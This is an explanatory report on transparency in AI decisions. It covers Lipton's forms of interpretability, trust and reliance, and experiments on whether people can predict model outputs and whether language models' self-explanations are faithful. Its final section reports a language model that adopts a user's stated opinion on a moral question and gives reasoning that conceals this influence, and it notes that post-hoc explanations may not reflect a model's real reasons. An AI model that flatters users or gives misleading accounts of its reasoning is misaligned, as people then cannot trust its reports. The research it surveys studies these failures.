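# Transparency of AI decisions: simulatability, explanations of single decisions and algorithmic transparency

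## What it means for an AI decision to be transparent

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can know how an AI system reaches its outputs. It matters most where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or medical treatment. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency was the most common principle.

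People use "transparent" to mean different things. A bank might call its lending software transparent because a clerk can work out beforehand what it will decide, because every rejected applicant gets a reason, or because the bank has published what data it used and how it built the software. A system can have one of these properties and lack the others.

### The training procedure, the model and one output

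Most automated decision systems begin with a training procedure, a program that takes in many past cases, each an input paired with the correct output, and searches for a function that reproduces the pairing. The resulting function is the model. Its parameters are the numbers that the search adjusts, and they determine how the model treats any input. After training, the model takes in a new case and returns an output. A person can understand the training procedure, the model, its parameters or a single output without understanding the others.

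A small lender makes a convenient example. For every application it computes

score = 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.8 × missed payments − 1

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. One applicant earns $40,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6, so the lender refuses her. The model here is the formula together with the cut-off at zero, its parameters are 0.05, −0.8 and −1, and the output is one refusal. The training procedure does not appear in the formula at all. Perhaps a program fitted the three numbers to records of who repaid past loans, but nobody could tell from the numbers which records it used or how it did the fitting.

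Some credit models in real use resemble this example. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which also gives each piece of information a weight and adds up the results. The inputs include the number of late payments, and FICO cites interpretability as a reason for choosing the method.

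### Lipton's scheme

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that the word covered several separate ideas. He first distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which concerns what information a model can provide besides its output. He then divided transparency by whether a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

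Transparency of the whole model is *simulatability*, the degree to which a person can work out what the model will output for a given input. In Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan model passes easily, since it needs only two multiplications and two subtractions. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine it to a range of several orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model, which weights its inputs and adds them up as the lender's does, becomes impossible to follow if it has enough inputs, and a compact neural network may then be easier to follow. He also notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, may hold a vast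 number of questions while any single case passes through only a few. A person might therefore be able to trace one decision through a tree that is too big to understand as a whole.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation of a model has a meaning a person can understand. Lipton's example is a branch of a decision tree that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the loan model, each missed payment subtracts 0.8 and each thousand dollars of income adds 0.05, so one missed payment is as bad as earning $16,000 less. The inputs must be meaningful too. If the lender replaced missed payments with an anonymous "factor 17", blended from dozens of account statistics, the sum would be just as easy to calculate, but nobody could say what that input meant.

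Lipton warns against trusting even meaningful weights too readily, because they can depend on the model's other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. Similarly, the lender's model has income as its only input besides missed payments, and the weight of 0.8 on a missed payment might well change if the lender added length of credit history and trained the model again.

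Lipton's last form is *algorithmic transparency*, which means understanding the learning procedure well enough to predict what it will produce. He notes that mathematicians can prove training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. When he wrote, the training methods for neural networks worked, but no one could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

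Unlike the forms of transparency above, a post-hoc explanation need not reveal the model's mechanism. It may be a sentence of text, an image with the influential regions highlighted, or a similar past case. Some post-hoc methods describe what a model has learned in general. In this report, a *decision-level explanation* is an account of why a system gave one particular output.

Lipton remarks that people have none of his forms of transparency, yet explain themselves constantly, and that they may decide by one process and explain by another. He gives the example of university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause was often racial or gender discrimination. Such an explanation lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

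The loan refusal shows how far apart these properties are:

- Simulatability lets the applicant find out what the lender will decide. She could have worked out her −0.6 before applying, and she can do the sum again next year.
- Decomposability lets her see what each item counted for. Income added 2, the missed payments took away 1.6, and every applicant starts from −1.
- A decision-level explanation tells her why she in particular was unsuccessful. The lender might write that she had missed two payments, and that with only one she would have scored 0.2 and got the loan. She could receive that letter without ever seeing the formula.
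- Algorithmic transparency bears on why a missed payment costs 0.8 and not, say, 0.3, at which she would have scored 0.4 and got the loan. To answer that, somebody has to know how the lender arrived at its numbers.

The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives two reasons why a borrower in her position would care. She may want to strengthen her next application, or she may want to contest the decision because it rests on a false premise. The formula is enough to help her strengthen an application, but it is little help in contesting the decision if her objection is that 0.8 is unfair.

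Researchers still design models to meet Lipton's definitions a decade later. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires its model to be simulatable, so that a biologist can carry out the computation for one example step by step, and decomposable, so that each part of the model has a clear meaning. The biologist can then trace a prediction to a particular pattern in the DNA, check it against known biology and plan a gene edit to test it.

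There is less agreement on how the properties relate. For instance, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) treat them as nested in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) summarises another way to divide the subject, proposed by the philosopher Kathleen Creel. She separates knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code carries it out, and of the program as it ran on one occasion. She calls the last of these run transparency, and it has no obvious counterpart in Lipton's list. If a software fault had cut the applicant's income from 40 to 4, the formula would still look sound, and only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

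### Two meanings of "algorithmic transparency"

Outside machine learning, "algorithmic transparency" usually covers much more than the algorithm and has little to do with whether training reaches a unique solution. For a computer scientist, an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step recipe for solving a class of problems, but Larsson and Heintz point out that writers on governance use the word much more broadly. They cite a report on algorithmic transparency for the European Parliament that lists seven things to address: algorithms, data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

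Official bodies use the term in the wider sense. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, which tells British public bodies how to publish details of their software, defines algorithmic transparency as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions". All government departments must publish these details. ISO/IEC's international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) similarly defines an AI system as transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it.

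Algorithmic transparency has a training sense, which is Lipton's, and a disclosure sense, which means making a system's data, goals and rules known to the people who use it, regulate it or live with its decisions. The lender would satisfy the training sense by showing that its method, run on its records, can yield only these three numbers. It would satisfy the disclosure sense by publishing the formula, its purpose and the source of the records. A regulator would almost certainly ask for that disclosure, while a mathematician might care about the training sense.

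Even within machine learning, the meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's three headings, but defines algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process from input to output. This definition covers the finished model but not its training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already moved toward it in 2019, when they wrote of a user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, although their example was still the mathematics of training.

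### Trust and reliance

Researchers who want transparent AI often give trust as the reason, and Lipton asked what they meant by it. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model, and interpretability adds nothing. But a model can do well at the task its makers set and badly at the one that matters. Lipton's example is software that forecasts crime to help police chiefs decide where to send officers. People might trust its predictions but not trust it to account for racial bias in the records they are based on.

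Trust may instead mean the ease a person feels with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no practical use. It may also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over control makes decisions no worse, but if it errs on cases that people get right, there is still reason to keep a person watching. A loan officer could feel at ease with the lender's simple formula but think it assesses borrowers poorly, or be fully confident in a neural network she can't understand.

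Engineers and psychologists had been studying trust in autopilots and factory controls long before this. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, what the person does with the system's help or advice. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. People also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note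 in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See give an example of each from before the current wave of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

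In the loan case, suppose an officer sees the model's recommendation to refuse a loan and makes the final decision. He overrelies on the model if he turns down an applicant on its advice when she would have repaid. He underrelies on it if he overrules it and she would have defaulted. Both terms describe his decision, regardless of how he feels about the software.

*Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts every recommendation of a very accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis count this as compliance, because the person has not told good advice from bad. They also conclude from recent experiments that researchers cannot tell from trust scores alone whether people rely on a system appropriately, and need to measure behaviour as well. These definitions fit tasks with a right answer, but Ibrahim and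 colleagues note that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. They also count it as overreliance when people delegate a decision that they ought not to delegate.

### From understanding to trust to better decisions

Much of the case for transparency assumes that people who understand a system will trust it, and that people who trust it will use it and make better decisions. Larsson and Heintz trace the first assumption to evidence that many AI applications go unused, partly because users do not trust them. Developers inferred that more explainable systems would be easier to understand and therefore to trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, finds this assumption in many studies and calls it the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term Kästner and colleagues coined in 2021.

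A rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation was good, because a good explanation can expose a fault, and then it should lower trust. If the loan officer learned that the software had counted one missed payment twice, for example, he should trust it less. People may also often rely on trust when they cannot understand a system. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people sometimes trust because they cannot get an explanation, and Lee and See had already described trust as guiding people when a machine is too complex to understand fully.

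The step from trust to better decisions looks even less certain, because more trust improves a decision only when the advice is right. Understanding would improve decisions through trust only if it made people more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice, case by case.

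## Simulatability: whether a person can predict what a model will output

Simulatability is the easiest of these properties to test, because a researcher can show people a case, ask them to predict the model's output and check their answers. It also has the most obvious link to better decisions, because someone who can predict a model's output should be able to anticipate some of its mistakes.

Researchers use "simulatability" in two ways. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can carry out its calculations. Many experimenters instead call a model simulatable to the extent that people predict its outputs correctly, by whatever method. A loan officer who has watched a neural network handle a few hundred applications may guess its decisions well without being able to do any of its calculations, while a clerk who has the lender's full formula may still predict a decision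 wrongly because of an arithmetic mistake.

### Running a model by hand

A clerk can apply the lender's formula in a few seconds. An applicant who earns $62,000 and has missed one payment scores 3.1 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.3 and gets the loan. With three missed payments she would score −0.3, and the lender would refuse her.

If the lender increases the number of inputs to 300, the model is still a weighted sum and each step is as easy as before, but the clerk has 300 multiplications and 300 additions or subtractions to do. At ten seconds a step, one applicant takes him an hour and forty minutes. If he makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, he will get through the small formula without a mistake 96% of the time, and through the large one about once in 400 attempts. He might do better to add up only the ten inputs that matter most and guess the decision from those. His guess would often be right,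 and it would count as simulation on the behavioural measure but not on Lipton's.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. These hardly differ for a linear model, because every case uses every weight. But a decision tree that applies ten yes-or-no questions to each applicant, with every answer leading to a different next question, contains 1,023 questions in total. A clerk can trace any one applicant through it in a minute or so, but he can't hold the whole tree in his head and say which sorts of people it refuses. This seriously limits his ability to foresee mistakes, since he would have to know which applicants to try.

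Lipton's definition leaves open whether the person may use pencil and paper. *Human knowledge models* considers only functions that people can evaluate in their heads in real time. Based on research into memory, it allows at most four yes-or-no variables, each used once, and at most four simple operations such as AND and OR. Linear regression fails this test because it needs too many decimal multiplications. The lender's formula would probably fail too, but a rule such as "refuse anyone who earns under $40,000 and has missed more than one payment" would pass.

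### How researchers measure it

In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed input. Asking the clerk to predict the decision for the applicant with one missed payment is a forward test. If he is told that decision and asked what it would be if she had missed three payments, the test is counterfactual. When the output is yes or no, researchers count correct answers. When it is a number, they can also measure *simulation error*, the absolute difference between the person's guess and the model's output.

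Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came close to testing Lipton's strict version. They had 1,000 people run small models by hand, using invented data so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some participants followed a decision tree drawn as a flow chart. Others filled in blanks to work through the arithmetic of either a logistic regression (a weighted sum like the lender's) or a neural network with only three units in its middle layer. Everyone then gave the output for a slightly changed input, with their earlier working still visible but no new blanks to fill in. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 930 for each type of model.

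| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give about 50% on either question alone. The scores are low for models this small, and more than a third of the answers on logistic regression were wrong even though the form showed every step. On changed inputs, people did no better than chance with the neural network. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each prediction needed. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees.

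The kind of operation matters as well as the number. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to a survey on mathematical formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output and others how it behaved as one variable changed. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted an equation to predict the result as a percentage:

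score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. The lender's formula has two variables, three constants and four operations, so its score is 79.1 − 1.8 − 2 = 75.3. Multiplying by one more constant would lower the score by 0.9 points, taking a cosine would lower it by 4.1, and taking the cosine of a square root would lower it by even more. The equation is only a rough guide. It accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores, and it is based on short formulas and gives a score far below zero for a 300-input model.

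### What makes a model harder to follow

Developers can't run an experiment on people every time they train a model, so they usually measure something simpler. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 methods on 216 datasets and labels them by model type, with decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. It uses tree size and the sparsity of linear models as stand-ins for interpretability. Whether size is the right measure depends on what people find difficult.

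Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied this with decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described aliens' food preferences or medical treatment, again to keep out prior knowledge. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the relevant conditions recurred and the number of new intermediate concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. For example, a lender might define applicants as "stretched" if they earn under $40,000 and have missed more than one payment, and then refuse stretched applicants with no savings. The clerk has to work out whether an applicant is stretched before he can apply the rule for refusing her.

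The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take a long break partway through. New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, whereas each additional rule added about one second. Across the ranges tested, new concepts added around 20 seconds and greater length around 10. Repeated conditions added a few seconds at most, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The ranking was the same for food and medicine, although the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of them.

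These effects are on time, and none of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. A hurried loan officer might make more mistakes instead of taking longer, but the experiments can't show that.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled a concept out in full than when the rules used a name defined on another line. The researchers had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter. Participants may have found it easier to read one long line than to look up a definition in another. The group's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), notes that participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer. In a longer list of rules, they could skip the lines that did not apply. This may partly explain why new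 concepts slowed them down so much.

People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward ones, and got more of them wrong. It is therefore harder for an applicant to work out what would change the lender's decision than to predict the decision itself.

### Whether explanations make a model more predictable

Many models are too big for anyone to run by hand, but an explanation could still help people predict their outputs. Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations on these predictions, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They compared five explanation methods on two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

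One method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs around one case and shows the weights. Anchor finds a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Prototype shows a similar past case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the output. The fifth method combines the other four.

In some earlier tests, researchers showed people an explanation and asked them to predict the model's output for the same case, which is trivial when the explanation includes the output. Also, if a model is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases other than the explained ones, and chose them so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for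 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The gain between rounds measured how much the explanations helped. The counterfactual test also compared predictions before and after explanations, but on edited versions of cases whose outputs people could see.

Thirty-two undergraduates took part, some of them twice, and gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on personal records. Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on personal records by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), but on film reviews by only 1 point. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by nearly 10 points (interval about 1 to 18), but had no detectable effect in forward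 tests. The combined method did not clearly help with either kind of data.

These results are weak evidence even for the two methods that seemed to work. The experiment included 20 before-and-after comparisons of accuracy, and about one would look significant at the usual threshold by chance alone. The intervals are also wide enough that some of the other methods may have helped by several points. Participants in the forward test could not look back at the examples, and some complained of trouble remembering what they had learned.

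An explanation can be accurate about one case and still not help people predict the next. In one counterfactual test, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the condition no longer applied and participants could not tell from it whether the output would change.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined method got some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly improve predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On film reviews, accuracy at a rating of 5 was somewhere between 3 points lower and 5 points higher than at a rating of 4. A developer who only asks users to rate explanations may learn very little about how well those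 users can predict the model.

Researchers still use the before-and-after design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' explanations of their own answers, with human participants and with language models as judges.

Because experiments on people are slow and costly, some researchers now have a language model, instead of people, read the explanations and predict another model's outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that such a simulator can score well without using the explanations. They too chose cases so that the model under study was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that had seen no explanations and no examples of the model's behaviour scored above 70%. To score that high, a simulator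 must match at least 40% of the model's errors. Presumably many of the same cases are difficult for both models, and both get them wrong in the same way.

Explanations raised these scores only a little, and with one of the four simulators they did not help at all. The gains were clearest on the hardest task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. An earlier team had tried to block the shortcut by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method.

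People can take the same shortcut. A film lover may predict a review classifier well because she and the classifier get the same sarcastic sentences wrong. A single simulatability score is therefore hard to interpret, whether the predictor is a person or a language model. The before-and-after design avoids much of this problem because what the film lover already knew affects her score in both rounds.

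### Whether people who can predict a model catch its mistakes

The argument for trusting a simulatable model is that a user who can predict its output can foresee its errors, and so knows when to follow it. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which a model trained on pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A doctor who could follow the model would see that it rated an asthmatic patient as low risk, and would know not to send him home. But she would need medical knowledge to recognize the error, because being able to predict the model's answer doesn't by itself show that the answer is wrong.

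Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the argument in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model was

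price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment of 925 square feet with one bathroom, that gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. A second version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, some participants saw the model's coefficients, the numbers that multiply each feature, and others saw only its predictions, which made four groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

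The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, people with a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new ones, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error (t = −12.06, where values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance). Those who saw the eight-feature formula had the highest error, higher even than people who saw no formula. Publishing a formula therefore does not guarantee that people can use it, and in this case the longer formula seems to have made their guesses worse.

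#### Following the model on ordinary apartments

The researchers expected people to stay closer to the model's predictions when they could see a simple formula. They measured *deviation*, the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate. On ordinary apartments, deviation did not differ significantly between people shown the visible two-feature model and those shown the hidden eight-feature one (t = 0.67). The difference was also not significant in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country (t = 0.49).

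People given any of the models estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's estimate. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

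Deviation has a weakness as a measure of reliance, because someone may end up close to the model simply by having agreed with it from the start. The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, therefore asked people for an estimate before they knew anything about the model and again after they saw its prediction. This allowed the researchers to calculate *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

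If someone first guesses $700,000, sees the model's prediction of $1 million and changes her guess to $850,000, the weight of advice is 150,000 ÷ 300,000 = 0.5. It is 0 if she keeps her first guess and 1 if she adopts the model's prediction. It is undefined if her first guess equals the prediction. The measure also ignores direction, so moving away from the prediction to $550,000 would give 0.5 too.

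In the planned comparison between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one, neither weight of advice (t = 1.27, p = 0.205) nor deviation (t = −0.87) differed significantly. Across all four groups, however, weight of advice did differ between visible and hidden coefficients (p = 0.0013), so the results don't justify concluding that transparency has no effect on how much people use advice. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no detectable difference.

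An earlier pilot gave some support to simple formulas. People who had seen the two-feature formula began to guess close to the model's prediction before seeing it, apparently because they had learned how much value the model assigned to a bathroom and a square foot. The researchers had to redesign the experiment to keep this from distorting the weight of advice.

#### Correcting the model on odd apartments

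Each of these experiments ended with two unusual apartments, included to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there are. One apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version of the model valued it at $1,190,000. People with a model estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people without one. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000.

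Participants who saw the formula corrected this last price less than those who did not, both in the first experiment (p = 0.003) and in the second (p < 0.001). If simulatability helps people catch errors, they should have corrected it more. For the less extreme apartment, deviation did not differ significantly between participants who saw the coefficients and those who did not. In the third experiment, the effect did not appear for either apartment.

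The researchers offer two explanations. One is information overload, since people busy with coefficients may fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The other is anchoring, in which estimates drift toward a number people already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had correctly guessed a very high number. Those who could not see the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and this mistake pulled their final estimates toward a more sensible price. Skill at simulation may therefore have made people's estimates worse. In the third experiment, people instead saw the price they had estimated before seeing the model.

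The fourth experiment was designed to separate these explanations. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its formula either visible or hidden, and did not have to guess its predictions. Half saw a red message saying that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was the invented apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't (t = −3.65 and −3.51 for the two apartments). With the message, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and 0.101).

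Anchoring on a guess of the model's output cannot fully explain the effect, since it reappeared when nobody made such a guess. The evidence for overload is less direct. The researchers did not measure what people looked at, and the visible formula had only three numbers, which is little information to cause overload. The message also asked people to take the odd layout into account, so it might have worked just as well on someone who had noticed the third bathroom but assumed that a formula with exact dollar values accounted for it correctly.

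The participants were also members of the public estimating prices in one neighbourhood, one apartment at a time. Estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms without help. The researchers themselves saw from the visible coefficients that the model put an unreasonable value on additional bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been much harder with a model whose workings they could not see.

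## Whether language models' own explanations make them predictable

Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The loan officer pastes in an application and asks for a decision. The answer depends on billions of parameters, so he can't work it out by hand, but he can ask the model for its reasons. Good reasons should help him predict its decision on the next applicant. For language models, simulatability usually means how well a person or a second model can predict the first model's answers from what the first model writes about itself.

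### Reasoning before the answer, or a justification after it

The officer can ask the model to reason step by step before it decides, and researchers call the resulting text a *chain of thought*. He can also ask for a justification after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation.

The order matters because a language model produces each word from the text that precedes it, so a justification written after the decision cannot affect it. The model writes the justification from the application and the word "refuse", continuing with the sort of text that tends to follow a refusal. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that language models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions. Two missed payments would be a good reason for a person to refuse the loan, but the model may have refused it for some other reason.

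A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, but something in the prompt may already have settled that answer, so that the reasoning only leads to a conclusion the model would have reached anyway. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast. The user added that they thought the answer was no. The model, gpt-oss-120b, also answered no, reasoning that taking a doughnut is a minor matter. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, it answered yes.

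*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that language models' explanations of their own answers come from introspection, and notes that sycophancy, among other things, can distort them. It also warns that faithfulness is hard to test because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A single mismatch between a model's explanation and what it does next may therefore be due to chance. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so a good result for one model or task is little reason to trust explanations for another.

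### Testing an explanation with follow-up questions

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation. Chen and colleagues instead tested whether people who read an explanation could infer the model's answers to related questions. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. One was whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The test had five steps:

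1. GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork.
2. Language models wrote follow-up questions that the explanation should help to answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. People read the explanation and inferred GPT-4's answer to each follow-up question. For pork belly they would infer yes. If the explanation did not imply an answer, the researchers dropped the question.
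4. GPT-4 answered the follow-up questions itself. It answered no to the one about pork belly.
5. The researchers counted how often the inferred answer matched the real one.

The result is *simulation precision*:

simulation precision = follow-up questions where the inferred answer matches the model's ÷ follow-up questions where the explanation implies an answer

If the researchers write ten follow-up questions, six remain after the third step, and GPT-4 answers five of those six as people expected, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. GPT-4's actual precision was close to this, at 81% with chains of thought and 84% with post-hoc explanations. GPT-3.5 scored 77% with both. On a second task, choosing which of two replies to an online post people preferred, precision was between 85% and 93%, with GPT-4 used in place of human readers. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better than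 post-hoc explanations, because the answer comes after them, but found no clear difference on either task.

To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02, where 1 would be perfect). Hase and Bansal had also found no evidence that people predicted a model better when they rated its explanations higher. If this holds generally, training a model to write explanations people like will not make it easier to predict.

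A serious weakness of simulation precision is that it does not measure how well people would have predicted the model's answers without the explanation. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's first answer, and not its explanation, might also have guessed that it would call pork belly hard to find. Readers also have to fill in missing facts from their own knowledge. From "omnivores can use chopsticks" they are expected to infer that pigs can use chopsticks, but a model that does not classify pigs as omnivores could answer no and still be consistent with its explanation.

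### Predictions with and without the explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They used the same collection of yes-or-no questions and had two language models, as judges, predict how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 0.302 when they were written before the answer (chains of thought) and 0.315 when they were written after it (post-hoc explanations). The stronger judge's accuracy rose by 0.149 and 0.156. As in the earlier study, reasoning before the answer had no clear advantage.

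These gains look bigger than they are. The judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge used GPT-4's chains of thought to predict its answers to follow-up questions:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge attempted | 57% | 91% |
| Correct, among those attempted | 84% | 88% |
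| Correct, among all questions | 48% | 81% |

The explanations mostly led the judge to guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the explanations would have raised its overall accuracy from about 69% to 85%, half the measured gain.

Hong and Roth also ran the test on 28 student volunteers, who had to choose yes or no every time. The explanations made them feel that they understood GPT-4 better, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. But their accuracy at predicting the model rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

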